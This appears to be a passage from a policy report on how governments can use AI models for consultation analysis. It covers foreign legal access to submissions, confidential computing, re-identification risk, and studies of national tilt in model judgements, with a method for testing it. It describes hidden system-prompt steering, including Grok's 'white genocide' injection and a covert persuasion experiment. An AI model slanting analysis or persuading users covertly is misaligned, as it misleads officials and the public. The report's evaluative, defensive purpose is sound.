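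An official who sends submissions to the United States should have one of those other tools ready, such as the EU's standard contractual clauses, because two previous frameworks failed. But the litigation matters less for disclosure than its publicity suggests. A ministry that uses an American company's servers in Frankfurt may normally send nothing to the United States, and so hardly need the framework. American courts could order the company to produce the text before the framework existed, and they will still be able to if it is struck down.

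### What companies have been made to do

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The data at issue came from UGAP, the central purchasing body for French schools, town halls and other local administrations, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. The inquiry asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee" it, in All About Industries' translation. ActuIA quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data." Carniaux added that this had never happened.

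The testimony is strong evidence about the law, because Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to give the opposite answer. It doesn't show how often authorities issue such orders. The French Senate's summary of the whole inquiry draws a political conclusion, faulting the state for failing to protect public data from the technology giants.

Companies' reports on government requests suggest that orders for this kind of data are rare. Amazon stated in 2025 that, since it began reporting the figure in 2020, no request had led it to give the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. This is reassuring about ordinary warrants but is weaker evidence about intelligence orders, whose numbers American law lets companies publish only in broad ranges.

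Private litigants, like foreign governments, can interfere with a ministry's data. The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to train models. OpenAI normally deleted users' content after 30 days, but in May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, in case they contained evidence. Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

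The order's effect on customers depended on their type of account. The Decoder reported that it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and customers who used OpenAI's programming interface without a zero data retention agreement. Under such an agreement, the provider keeps no inputs or outputs after answering. The order did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with zero retention. OpenAI said it had nothing to preserve for zero-retention customers because it never stored their prompts and answers.

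The duty ended with the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved on 9 October. OpenAI could again delete new conversations from 26 September onwards. It still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). If an analyst in Ottawa or Wellington had pasted a submission into a personal ChatGPT account in June 2025 and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI would probably still have had to keep the model's answer, including anything it repeated from the submission.

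The order required OpenAI to keep data, not to give it to a government, but someone else can later demand text that a company has kept. A private lawsuit with no connection to the ministry was enough to override a 30-day deletion policy.

### What each safeguard protects

Ministries turn first to regional hosting as a safeguard. It keeps text off transatlantic cables, where Latombe's complaint about bulk collection applies, and gives local regulators premises they can inspect, but the host remains under the same state's jurisdiction. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, note that Microsoft and Amazon promise compensation if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR, and read such promises as an admission that technical controls leave American jurisdiction in place. Officials should ask where the model runs as well as where the host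 keeps the files, because some cloud services store text in the chosen region but process it wherever they have spare capacity.

Zero data retention worked well in the OpenAI case and costs little, but a ministry usually has to take the provider's word that it keeps nothing. It also covers only the provider's copies, and the same text may remain for years in the consultation tool's database, on a contractor's laptop and in the host's backups. It works best against orders for past records. An intelligence directive can require a company to help collect communications as they arrive, so deleting each answer afterwards would not be a complete defence.

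Abuse monitoring can override a provider's promise about data retention without anyone noticing. Providers commonly keep inputs and outputs for about 30 days to detect misuse, and their staff may read material that an automatic filter flags. Some large customers can get an exemption. DSIT says that Consult's suppliers cannot see the responses, but this would be fully true only with such an exemption. The exemption matters most for the most sensitive consultations. Responses about child abuse, knife crime or terrorism contain the words that filters look for, so a reviewer is more likely to read a victim's account than a complaint about buses.

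#### Why the model has to see the text

Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the right key can read it. This protects messages well when the company handling them only has to deliver them. When the messaging service Signal received a subpoena in October 2026, it could provide only the dates an account was created and last connected, because it holds no readable messages.

A language model cannot work this way. It splits the care worker's sentence into short pieces, converts each piece into numbers and multiplies those numbers by its weights. If the text were still encrypted, the numbers would not represent what she wrote, and the model could not find themes in it. So even if her answer is encrypted on its way to the data centre and on the disk there, the computer must decrypt it in memory before the model can process it. There are techniques for calculating directly on encrypted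 data, but they are far too slow for large models.

Customer-held encryption keys can protect submissions only when the tool isn't processing them. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their keys outside its cloud and withdraw access at any time, which makes stored files unreadable to the company. If an order arrives a year after the consultation closes and the ministry has withdrawn the key, Microsoft can hand over only encrypted text. But while the tool is sorting responses, the ministry has to let the key decrypt them, so the host's machines hold readable text.

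Confidential computing is meant to prevent a host's own administrators from reading data while it is being processed. The processor encrypts the part of memory it is working in. Before sending anything, the customer's software gets a signed statement from the processor identifying the program it is running, and releases the key only if that program is the expected one. This makes it much harder for a host to comply with an order to disclose submissions, because it would have to break the protection on its own equipment. Confidential computing is probably the best option for a ministry that needs a closed model.

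Confidential computing still requires trust in the chip's maker and in every program inside the protected area, including any that writes logs. It is also vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. In October 2025, American university researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which a cheap device attached to a server's memory extracted secrets from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. The company hosting the server could attach such a device much more easily than an intruder in a guarded data centre could, and a foreign court would address its order to that company.

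#### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting names and addresses from responses before they reach the model takes little effort, and every ministry should do it. In May 2025, DSIT recorded that it only formatted Consult's input and left the free text unchanged, so any deletion would have had to happen earlier, in the department that ran the consultation.

People identify themselves through what they describe, even when they don't give their names. A care worker might mention her job, her rural district and a shift that ends after the last bus. Those details together may fit only three people, and her manager could probably tell which of them wrote the submission. A paragraph of personal experience usually contains more than three facts, and the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that three (postcode, sex and date of birth) were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans.

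A ministry could delete these details too, but her argument depends on the shift pattern and the last bus. Without them, the ministry would learn only that she supports the cap. Removing names can also make duplicates harder to find, but a simple program on the ministry's own computers can look for most of them before the ministry sends the text elsewhere.

### A refugee's response on sanctions

For the care worker, disclosure would probably be embarrassing at worst. It could do more harm to a man who left China after police questioned him about his work for a labour group. He now lives in an EU country whose foreign ministry is consulting on sanctions against companies that use forced labour. He leaves the name field blank but describes a factory where he worked, the years he was there and an official who visited. He also mentions that his sister still lives in the town.

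The table traces his answer through three ways of running the model.

| Where the model runs | Who holds readable text | States that could lawfully demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American model in an American company's local data centre | The ministry and the host; the provider too, if it keeps logs | His new country and the United States |
| A Chinese company's online service, which a contractor uses | The ministry, the contractor and the Chinese company | His new country, China, and any other state with power over the contractor |
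| Open-weight model on the ministry's own machines | The ministry | His new country |

If an American company hosts the citizen's submission, American authorities could obtain it with a criminal warrant in limited circumstances, because importing goods made with forced labour is illegal in the United States and his account could be evidence. Section 702 gives them broader powers to obtain it, since he is a foreigner abroad and describes matters of interest to American intelligence. He may not much mind American access. The Chinese authorities have no lawful claim on a text that an American company holds in Europe, although a company with business in China could face pressure there.

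With the Chinese service, the state he fled could ask the company for his response, and the company would be legally required to cooperate and keep the request secret. No foreign ministry would choose this arrangement for a consultation on sanctions. But a contractor might pick the cheapest service available, or an analyst might paste the text into a free chatbot, and his sister's safety would then depend on whether anyone had filled in the inventory.

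If the ministry keeps his submission on its own machines, only his new country's courts and police can lawfully demand it, though the ministry must also release whatever that country's freedom of information law requires. If the ministry backs up its files to an American cloud, the last row should also list the United States.

Leaving the name field blank doesn't help much in any of the three cases. An official who knows the town could identify him in an afternoon from the factory, the dates and the sister. For a consultation like this, the ministry could offer a separate channel that no outside model processes and say so on the form, so that people can decide how much to tell.

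### Rare orders and public responses

Many officials would say this worry is exaggerated. Legal orders for foreign governments' cloud data seem to be rare. A foreign court or spy agency has no interest in the care worker's answer, and governments publish many consultation responses anyway, sometimes with names. Data can also be stolen, and a small ministry's own servers may be easier to break into than those of a large cloud company with hundreds of security staff. Moving the model in-house could therefore lower the legal risk but raise the overall risk.

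For routine consultations this reply is mostly right. If the department will publish every response on its website in March, it gains little by paying for confidential computing in January. For the bus consultation, it would be enough to remove names, require zero retention and use a regional host, and the money saved could pay for people to check the themes.

The reply applies only to material the government would publish, and some submissions are confidential by agreement. Companies disclose costs and trade secrets to regulators, whistleblowers describe their employers, and people like the refugee write on the understanding that nobody outside the ministry will read their submissions. Even if the average risk is low, theirs is higher, because they write a disproportionate share of the few responses that a foreign agency would want.

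Unpublished advice is even more valuable. A draft setting out which sanctions a minister would accept, and which she would drop under pressure, would be useful to any government negotiating with hers. Section 702 and its Chinese counterpart exist to obtain such information, and little can be inferred about their use from the figures on criminal warrants.

Departments are most likely to overlook officials' prompts, since few people think of an instruction to a chatbot as a document. An official might ask a model to list the weakest points in the case for a fare cap, draft a reply to the unions, and estimate the cost of abandoning the policy before the election. Anyone who read those requests in order could see what the government was considering before it had told anyone. Because the requests contain no citizen's personal data, a data protection review could miss them. A department can protect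 prompts as it protects the advice officials use them to write. For sensitive topics, that means running a model on its own machines or not using one.

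## Judging whether the provider tilts policy analysis

A ministry that runs a model on its own machines can keep outsiders from reading its submissions and prompts, but this doesn't change the model's judgements. Suppose a trade official pastes in a proposal for a shared digital customs system, mentions that China supports it, and asks for the main risks. The answer may list surveillance and strategic dependence. If a colleague pastes in the same proposal but names the European Union as the supporter, the answer may list implementation costs instead. Either list would look normal in a briefing, and each official would see only one. A tilt here means a consistent lean in a model's judgements that the user did not ask for.

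### Where a provider can shape an answer

Post-training has the most lasting effect because it changes the model's weights. The habits the model learns from the provider's raters also carry over to topics that nobody rated.

A provider can also add hidden instructions, usually in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. The provider can change this text in minutes without retraining the model. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recounts that in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users noticed quickly because the claims were so out of place. An instruction to put the cost to taxpayers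 first in every policy summary would be much harder to notice.

Refusal rules come partly from post-training and partly from separate filters that check the text going in or out. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 models the same requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, and their average refusal rates ranged from about 1 to 35 per cent. The models refused requests set in government more often than average. An official using a model directly will notice a refusal, but if the model refuses to analyse a consultation response, an automated tool might record that response as raising no themes.

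Routing means the service chooses which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT chose for each message between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. Two officials who ask such a service the same question may get answers from different models under the same product name.

Updates can change a model's judgement from one week to the next. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it made the model flatter users. An official who asked that version whether a fare cap was a sound idea would probably have received more encouragement than a week earlier. Customers who use a model through an API can often keep using the same version until the provider retires it.

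A ministry that runs open weights itself controls the system prompt, the routing and the updates, but not the original post-training.

### What the American and Chinese governments require

The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The second exception is wide, because a provider can comply by disclosing its system prompt or specifications instead of changing the model.

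The order's example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Other governments consult the public on these subjects. A ministry that asks whether police stop minorities unfairly needs a model that accurately reports respondents' claims of systemic racism, regardless of the US government's view of the concept.

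The White House budget office (OMB) explained how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025). Its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the order's reference to diversity. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, and must also ask for a way to report biased outputs. They may ask about system prompts, content filters, bias tests, training done outside the United States and changes made to comply with another government's rules. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

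The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, wants to put the principles into a standard contract clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), published in March, would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance. The June revision drops this qualifier and would require them to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, submitted comments.

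These rules cover only what American agencies buy. But a provider saves money by selling everyone the same model, so a change made to satisfy Washington could also affect the model a New Zealand ministry uses. That ministry can use OMB's list of questions, rewording the last one to ask what the provider has changed to satisfy the US government.

China regulates what models may produce for the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a service must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of test questions it ought to decline and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer.

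The Chinese measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not directly cover a copy that a foreign ministry downloads. However, if a developer post-trains a model to pass the test at home and then publishes the weights, the ministry gets the effects of that training, though not any filters that the developer runs only on its own website.

### How post-training changes the side a model takes

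In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) looked for the stage of training at which models come to prefer one country over another. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese developers. The base versions had only been through pre-training, while the chat versions had also been through post-training.

The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft after it entered the first country's airspace. They had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent filled in 28 pairs of countries. They also varied which country was the aggressor and which came first, so that a preference for the victim or the first name would cancel out. They based their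 main results on the 31 of 79 accounts in which the models' answers to the two questions were mostly consistent.

Bladon and Bent measured the probability that the model assigned to each answer and expressed it in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of favouring China ÷ probability of favouring the other country)

The scores are log-odds, so zero means that the model is evenly split. Raising e (about 2.72) to the power of the score gives the ordinary odds. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 in English, or odds of 0.86 to 1, which means it favoured China 46 per cent of the time. The chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1, and favoured China 95 per cent of the time.

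Six of the seven models shifted in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country or region. The three Western models moved away from China, which does not mean they moved towards France or the United States. The model from Mistral, a French company, favoured France only when the questions were in French. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring it. The fourth, 01.AI's Yi, moved slightly against China.

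The count of six in seven is weak evidence. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A second test, which accounts for the size of each shift, reaches the usual standard of significance (p = 0.032), but it is still based on only seven models. One of the six, Zhipu's GLM, is also doubtful because its base version may already have had some post-training.

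The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The accounts also left out the subjects on which Chinese developers' preferences are likely to be strongest, such as Taiwan and Xinjiang. Most importantly for officials, few people use a model to pick A or B without explanation. When Bladon and Bent let the models write a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen's final choices split almost evenly between China and its opponents. The underlying odds still favoured China, but only by about 2.3 to 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that post-training can give a model a national preference, but it does not show how much of that preference would appear in a written briefing.

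Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, regardless of the countries involved, reduced its odds on the main question from about 22:1 to about 4:1, which is still a clear preference. Qwen also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so an official who wants to hide the countries' identities should use labels such as "Country A" rather than made-up names.

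### How a supporter's name changes a policy's score

Policy work involves judging proposals more often than conflicts. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two policies from 0 to 100. One would create a shared digital customs platform to simplify export paperwork, and the other a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents. Only the last sentence of each policy varied, naming the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. The models rated each combination of policy and supporter ten times with a number alone and ten times with a short justification.

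The table gives the average scores for American and Chinese support, with the two policies combined.

| Model | US support, score only | Chinese support, score only | US support, with reasons | Chinese support, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

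European support scored about the same as American support. Russian support usually scored lowest, at 36.2 for Gemini without reasons. The deduction also varied by type of policy. For Chinese support, Claude took 8 points off the customs platform and about 27 off the cyber platform.

DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, rated policies almost the same regardless of who supported them, but when asked for reasons it rated Chinese-backed policies 13 points below American-backed ones. Asking Gemini for reasons narrowed the gap. Officials often ask for reasons to check a model's judgement, but here the request changed the ratings. A ministry that tests a model only with a form of question its officials don't use could therefore find a tilt that doesn't affect their work, or miss one that does.

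The written reasons resembled the customs example at the start of this section. The models treated Western support as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of surveillance risk, dependence or hidden motives. This is sometimes reasonable. For example, a competent official would ask who runs a shared system for reporting cyber attacks, because the answer affects security. But if a model lowers the score and its output doesn't show how much of the reduction is due to the supporter, the minister receives a score that already includes a judgment she should make herself.

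Ten runs are enough to detect gaps as large as Gemini's. The main weakness is that the study used only two policies, both mild and technical, so the scores don't show how the models would treat a contested tax or a sanctions package. Chupilkin presents the scores as results for particular prompts and model versions on particular dates.

### Why the developer's country predicts only some results

An earlier study did find a pattern by region. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, each model then judged how favourable its own description was. The first request is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, because it gives no hint that anyone is measuring opinions.

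The descriptions varied with the developer's home region. American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models working in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the developer from that of the language, and language has an effect of its own. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, five of them American, and found they rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English. A government that works in several languages could therefore get answers with different leanings from the same model.

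Martorell and colleagues found no such pattern by developer in their 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese. In one part of the experiment, they varied the nationality of the person asking for help and of the party who would be affected. Models from both countries were somewhat more likely to help weaken a party on the American side than one on the Chinese side. The odds of refusal were about 17 per cent lower when the target was on the American side, though raw refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

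These results don't contradict one another, because each experiment measured a different behaviour. A model can describe Chinese leaders favourably and still give a Chinese-backed policy a low score. The experiments also used different models. Bladon and Bent tested small ones, while other experiments used large commercial systems. The models in the study by Buyl and colleagues date from 2024.

A developer's country therefore helps decide which subjects to test first, but it is a poor substitute for testing. A ministry that chose DeepSeek over GPT-5 to avoid a bias against Chinese proposals would still have encountered that bias when its officials asked the model for reasons. If it had chosen GPT-5 to avoid foreign ideology, it would have acquired a different set of assumptions about which governments to trust.

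### Tilt by design and tilt by accident

None of these experiments shows a provider deliberately steering a foreign government. Bladon and Bent say their data cannot distinguish a deliberate aim from a side effect. A company that trains a model to be more helpful or to refuse fewer harmless questions may also change how the model judges countries. The company's raters may also share assumptions that none of them would consider political.

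The political content of AI models is sometimes shaped deliberately. China's rules require it in products for the domestic public, and someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions on purpose, even if the company had not approved the change. A ministry in another country that used a Chinese model or Grok could be affected without being the target. Steering a particular government would go further. The provider would risk losing customers worldwide if anyone found out, so it would need a strong reason, such as pressure from its own government during a trade dispute.

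An accidental tilt can distort a minister's briefing as much as a deliberate one, but intent affects how easily the tilt can be found and fixed. A public test of the model will probably reveal an accidental tilt, and a provider that learns of one has good reason to fix it. A deliberate instruction to tilt the analysis could apply to only one customer's account, where outside researchers would not see it. A ministry should therefore run its tests through the same account and tool that its officials use, with prompts that look like ordinary work.

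### Whether a tilted model changes minds

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they gave some participants, for eight weeks, a version secretly instructed to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

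The hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, and the 0.034 effect is barely statistically significant.

The covert version had little effect, partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Of the participants in that group, 40 per cent never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to the site to encourage economic topics. When the chatbot did mention it, the remarks were short and did little to persuade. Participants also rated this version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. These results suggest that a company would have difficulty swaying the public through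 everyday chats.

The voters mostly talked to the chatbot about other things, but an official who asks for an analysis of a fare cap gets several paragraphs on the fare cap, so any tilt on that subject reaches her every time. In a smaller test that comes closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues told participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was either balanced or favourable to social media. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income, although the participants had no warning that the chatbot was taking a side.

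Officials also tend to ask AI for text that is dense with information, such as policy briefings, and this kind of text persuades best. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, largely because it could supply more information more quickly. An official reading a briefing may have no independent knowledge to compare it with. Persuasiveness also varies by provider. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and Grok the least.

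Labelling a briefing as AI-generated would probably not protect its readers from being swayed by it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment in which written messages moved Americans' views of policies by almost 10 points, and a label naming AI as the author made no difference.

Officials are probably harder to influence than voters. Many know their subject well, and people with firm, informed views are usually difficult to persuade. A briefing also passes through colleagues, lawyers and other departments before a minister acts on it, and interest groups point out what it leaves out. These protections are strongest on major, contested policies and weakest on the routine technical proposals that a single official handles in an afternoon, which are the kind Chupilkin tested. All these persuasion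 experiments studied members of the public, so the size of the effect on officials is unknown. But even a small effect may justify an inexpensive test, because a minister's decision affects far more people than one voter's opinion.

### An endorser test for a ministry's own policies

One analyst could repeat Chupilkin's method in a few days, without access to the model's weights or help from the provider.

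1. Choose twelve short policy texts from the ministry's own past work, including some contested ones. Remove anything that reveals who proposed them.
2. Make five versions of each text. Four end with a sentence naming a supporter: the ministry's own government, the provider's home country, that country's main rival and a neighbouring state. The fifth names nobody, which makes it possible to see whether a name raises or lowers the score. (Chupilkin's experiment had no such version.)
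3. Ask for a score from 0 to 100, once with a number alone and once with reasons, using the instructions that officials normally use. Start a new conversation each time.
4. Repeat each request ten times, in random order, and record the date and model version. This produces 12 × 5 × 2 × 10 = 1,200 answers.
5. For each text, subtract the average score under one supporter from the average under another. Analyse the answers with and without reasons separately.

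Suppose the model gives a customs proposal an average of 78 with American support and 66 with Chinese support, a gap of 12 points. If the gaps for this and the other eleven texts average 9 points, with a standard deviation of 6, the standard error is 6 ÷ √12, or about 1.7. Multiplying this by 2.2, the usual factor for twelve observations, gives a margin of about 4 points. The true average gap for texts like these is then probably between 5 and 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

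Adding texts improves the test more than adding runs, because repeated runs only show how consistently the model treats the same text. The ministry should also decide how large a gap it would accept before it starts. Otherwise it will be tempted to call any result acceptable once the tool is in use.

The ministry can compare the model with a group of officials by giving them the same texts, with each official seeing only one version of each. If officials also take 9 points off for Chinese support, the model is reproducing the ministry's own view, which may or may not be justified. If they take off only 2, the model is penalising Chinese support more heavily than the ministry does. Someone should also read the model's reasons with the supporters' names blacked out. If that person can still guess the supporter from the list of risks, the name is affecting the analysis as well as the score.

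For domestic policy, the ministry can replace the countries with domestic groups. It might attribute the bus fare cap to a transport union, a bus operators' association, the governing party or the opposition. This version is more relevant to the care worker, whose argument should carry the same weight whoever else supports the cap.

If the gap is too large, officials can leave the supporter out when they ask for an analysis, then ask separately what difference the supporter makes. They can decide for themselves how much weight to give the second answer. This works better than telling the model to be neutral, since Qwen still showed a clear preference after being told to.

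The test detects only reactions to names. A model could mark down every proposal for public spending, or drop awkward arguments from a consultation summary, and still pass. To check for bias on substance, the ministry can write pairs of opposing proposals, such as a rise and an equal cut in bus subsidies, and see whether the model's scores differ from the officials' in a consistent direction. It should keep all these texts unpublished so that they don't enter a later model's training data, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the version.

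## Checking a model's summary of what the public said

The endorser test cannot show whether a summary of ten thousand responses has left out the care worker's argument. Canada's consultation on its AI strategy is a good case for studying omission because the ministry used models from four companies, then published both its summary and the original responses.

### How Canada sorted 64,600 answers

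Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the innovation ministry, ran the consultation online from 1 to 31 October 2025. Several of its 26 questions concerned sovereignty, including how much computing capacity of its own the country would need. More than 11,300 people and organisations submitted over 64,600 answers, making it the largest consultation in ISED's history. Separately, a task force of 28 experts wrote 32 reports. The summary of the answers and reports came out on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026).

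In that summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), ISED says it used SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey product, and its own pipeline with four language models: Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, Claude Haiku from Anthropic and Gemini Flash from Google. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and staff checked the results at several stages. ISED analysed the expert reports in the same way. It paraphrased or copied some of the published text from the pipeline's output.

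ISED named every provider, published a separate page on its use of AI and released the raw answers along with all 32 reports, which is more than most governments disclose. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa suspects that governments have already processed other consultations with AI without telling anyone. She adds that critics could test ISED's summary only because ISED had been so open.

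ISED did not publish its prompts, explain which model did which task, or say how many people expressed any view. It reports "at least a 90% success rate" in assigning answers to categories, without explaining how it measured success. At 90 per cent, 6,460 of the 64,600 answers would be in the wrong category. If those errors were spread evenly, the overall results would hardly change. But a view that appeared in 1 per cent of answers would be in only about 650 answers, so the models could misfile every one and ISED could still report a rate above 90 per cent.

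The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost, in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, asks why the job needed four models, whether any responses left Canada and whether anyone screened them for personal details first. Respondents could not opt out. Using several providers may also have increased the risk of disclosure, because more companies handled the responses.

All four companies, including Canada's Cohere, had a commercial interest in the strategy. The French edition, *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d’IA* (2026), lists Joëlle Pineau, Cohere's head of AI, as a member of the task force, so a Cohere model may have helped to summarise her advice to the government. Nothing suggests that this affected the result.

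### Two attempts to check the summary

For *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist uploaded the 32 expert reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and disagreements, and compared the results with ISED's account. He concluded that ISED had consistently softened the experts' advice. By his reading, the experts thought Canada did excellent research but failed to turn it into products and large companies, while ISED presented every area as an equal priority. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt domestic firms. Some thought government grants had become counterproductive and that the state should buy from Canadian companies instead.

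ISED's text supports Geist on the last point. One paragraph recommends "moonshot funding and grants" and then reports a broad consensus on modernising procurement, without indicating that some experts saw procurement as a replacement for grants. The contrast is weaker on slow government, because ISED does mention outdated IT systems and risk-averse purchasing.

One weakness of his method is that he asked for disagreements, and a model will list some when asked. ISED may have asked for something else. ChatGPT was also hardly an independent check, because it comes from OpenAI, one of ISED's own suppliers. Better support comes from Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser who looked through some of the reports. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* quotes him as saying that the experts' diagnosis is "often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions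 are not".

BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, then tried to supply the missing numbers for the public's answers. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, its staff listed keywords for four themes and used a short program to count the entries that contained them. Language about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 per cent of entries and language about harms in 34.6 per cent. By theme, the shares were 35 per cent for economic growth, 32 for ethical harms, 27 for environmental harms and 21 for productivity.

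A keyword shows what an answer mentions, but not the writer's view of it. "Privacy rules are strangling my start-up" would count as a concern about harm, and "AI will bring no growth to my town" as a mention of economic benefit. People also repeat the words of the question. ISED asked how research could remain "ethically grounded" and what should change in the "business enabling environment", so some answers probably contain "ethical" or "environment" without expressing any worry. BetaKit's numbers are good enough to show that neither benefits nor harms dominated, but too crude to interpret the one-point difference between them.

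ISED's headings follow the order of its questionnaire, so BetaKit is unconvincing when it also suggests that putting AI adoption second gave productivity too much prominence. The more serious problem is that ISED describes views with phrases such as "strongly emphasized" and "many warned". Its summary mentions environmental harm in most parts, but a reader cannot tell whether 3 or 30 per cent of respondents raised it. When BetaKit asked how ISED had weighted the responses, the minister's office referred it to the published summary and data.

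### Why nobody can yet blame a provider

Three of the four models were American, and the consultation was partly about reducing dependence on American technology. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that foreign models toned down the result, because at least four things could have had the same effect.

ISED's instructions could have led the model to smooth over disputes. The ministry valued its pipeline for producing "high-level, public language summaries", and almost any model asked for one will smooth over disputes. The categories could also have had this effect. If "regulation" is a theme, it will include answers both for and against strict rules, and a summary of them will say that people care about regulation.

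Officials could have softened the text while editing. Scassa points out that people often spin summaries, and she found a shift within ISED's document. In the main part, respondents call for strict regulation of generative AI and penalties for companies that break the rules. The conclusion is mostly about regulatory clarity, certification, audits and education, though it keeps a call for strict liability laws, under security, which Scassa overlooks. A model may have drafted both passages, or an official may have written the conclusion with the government's plans in mind.

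The remaining possible explanation is the model itself. Post-training often rewards balanced, agreeable answers, and a summary in that style would make experts sound less divided than they were.

ISED could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If it gave each model alone the same instructions and categories, differences between the summaries would show how much the choice of model matters. It could then keep one model and explicitly ask for disagreements to see the effect of the instructions. Comparing the pipeline's output with the published text would show what officials changed. An outsider could do this only roughly, since the prompts and drafts aren't public.

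### Which views models leave out

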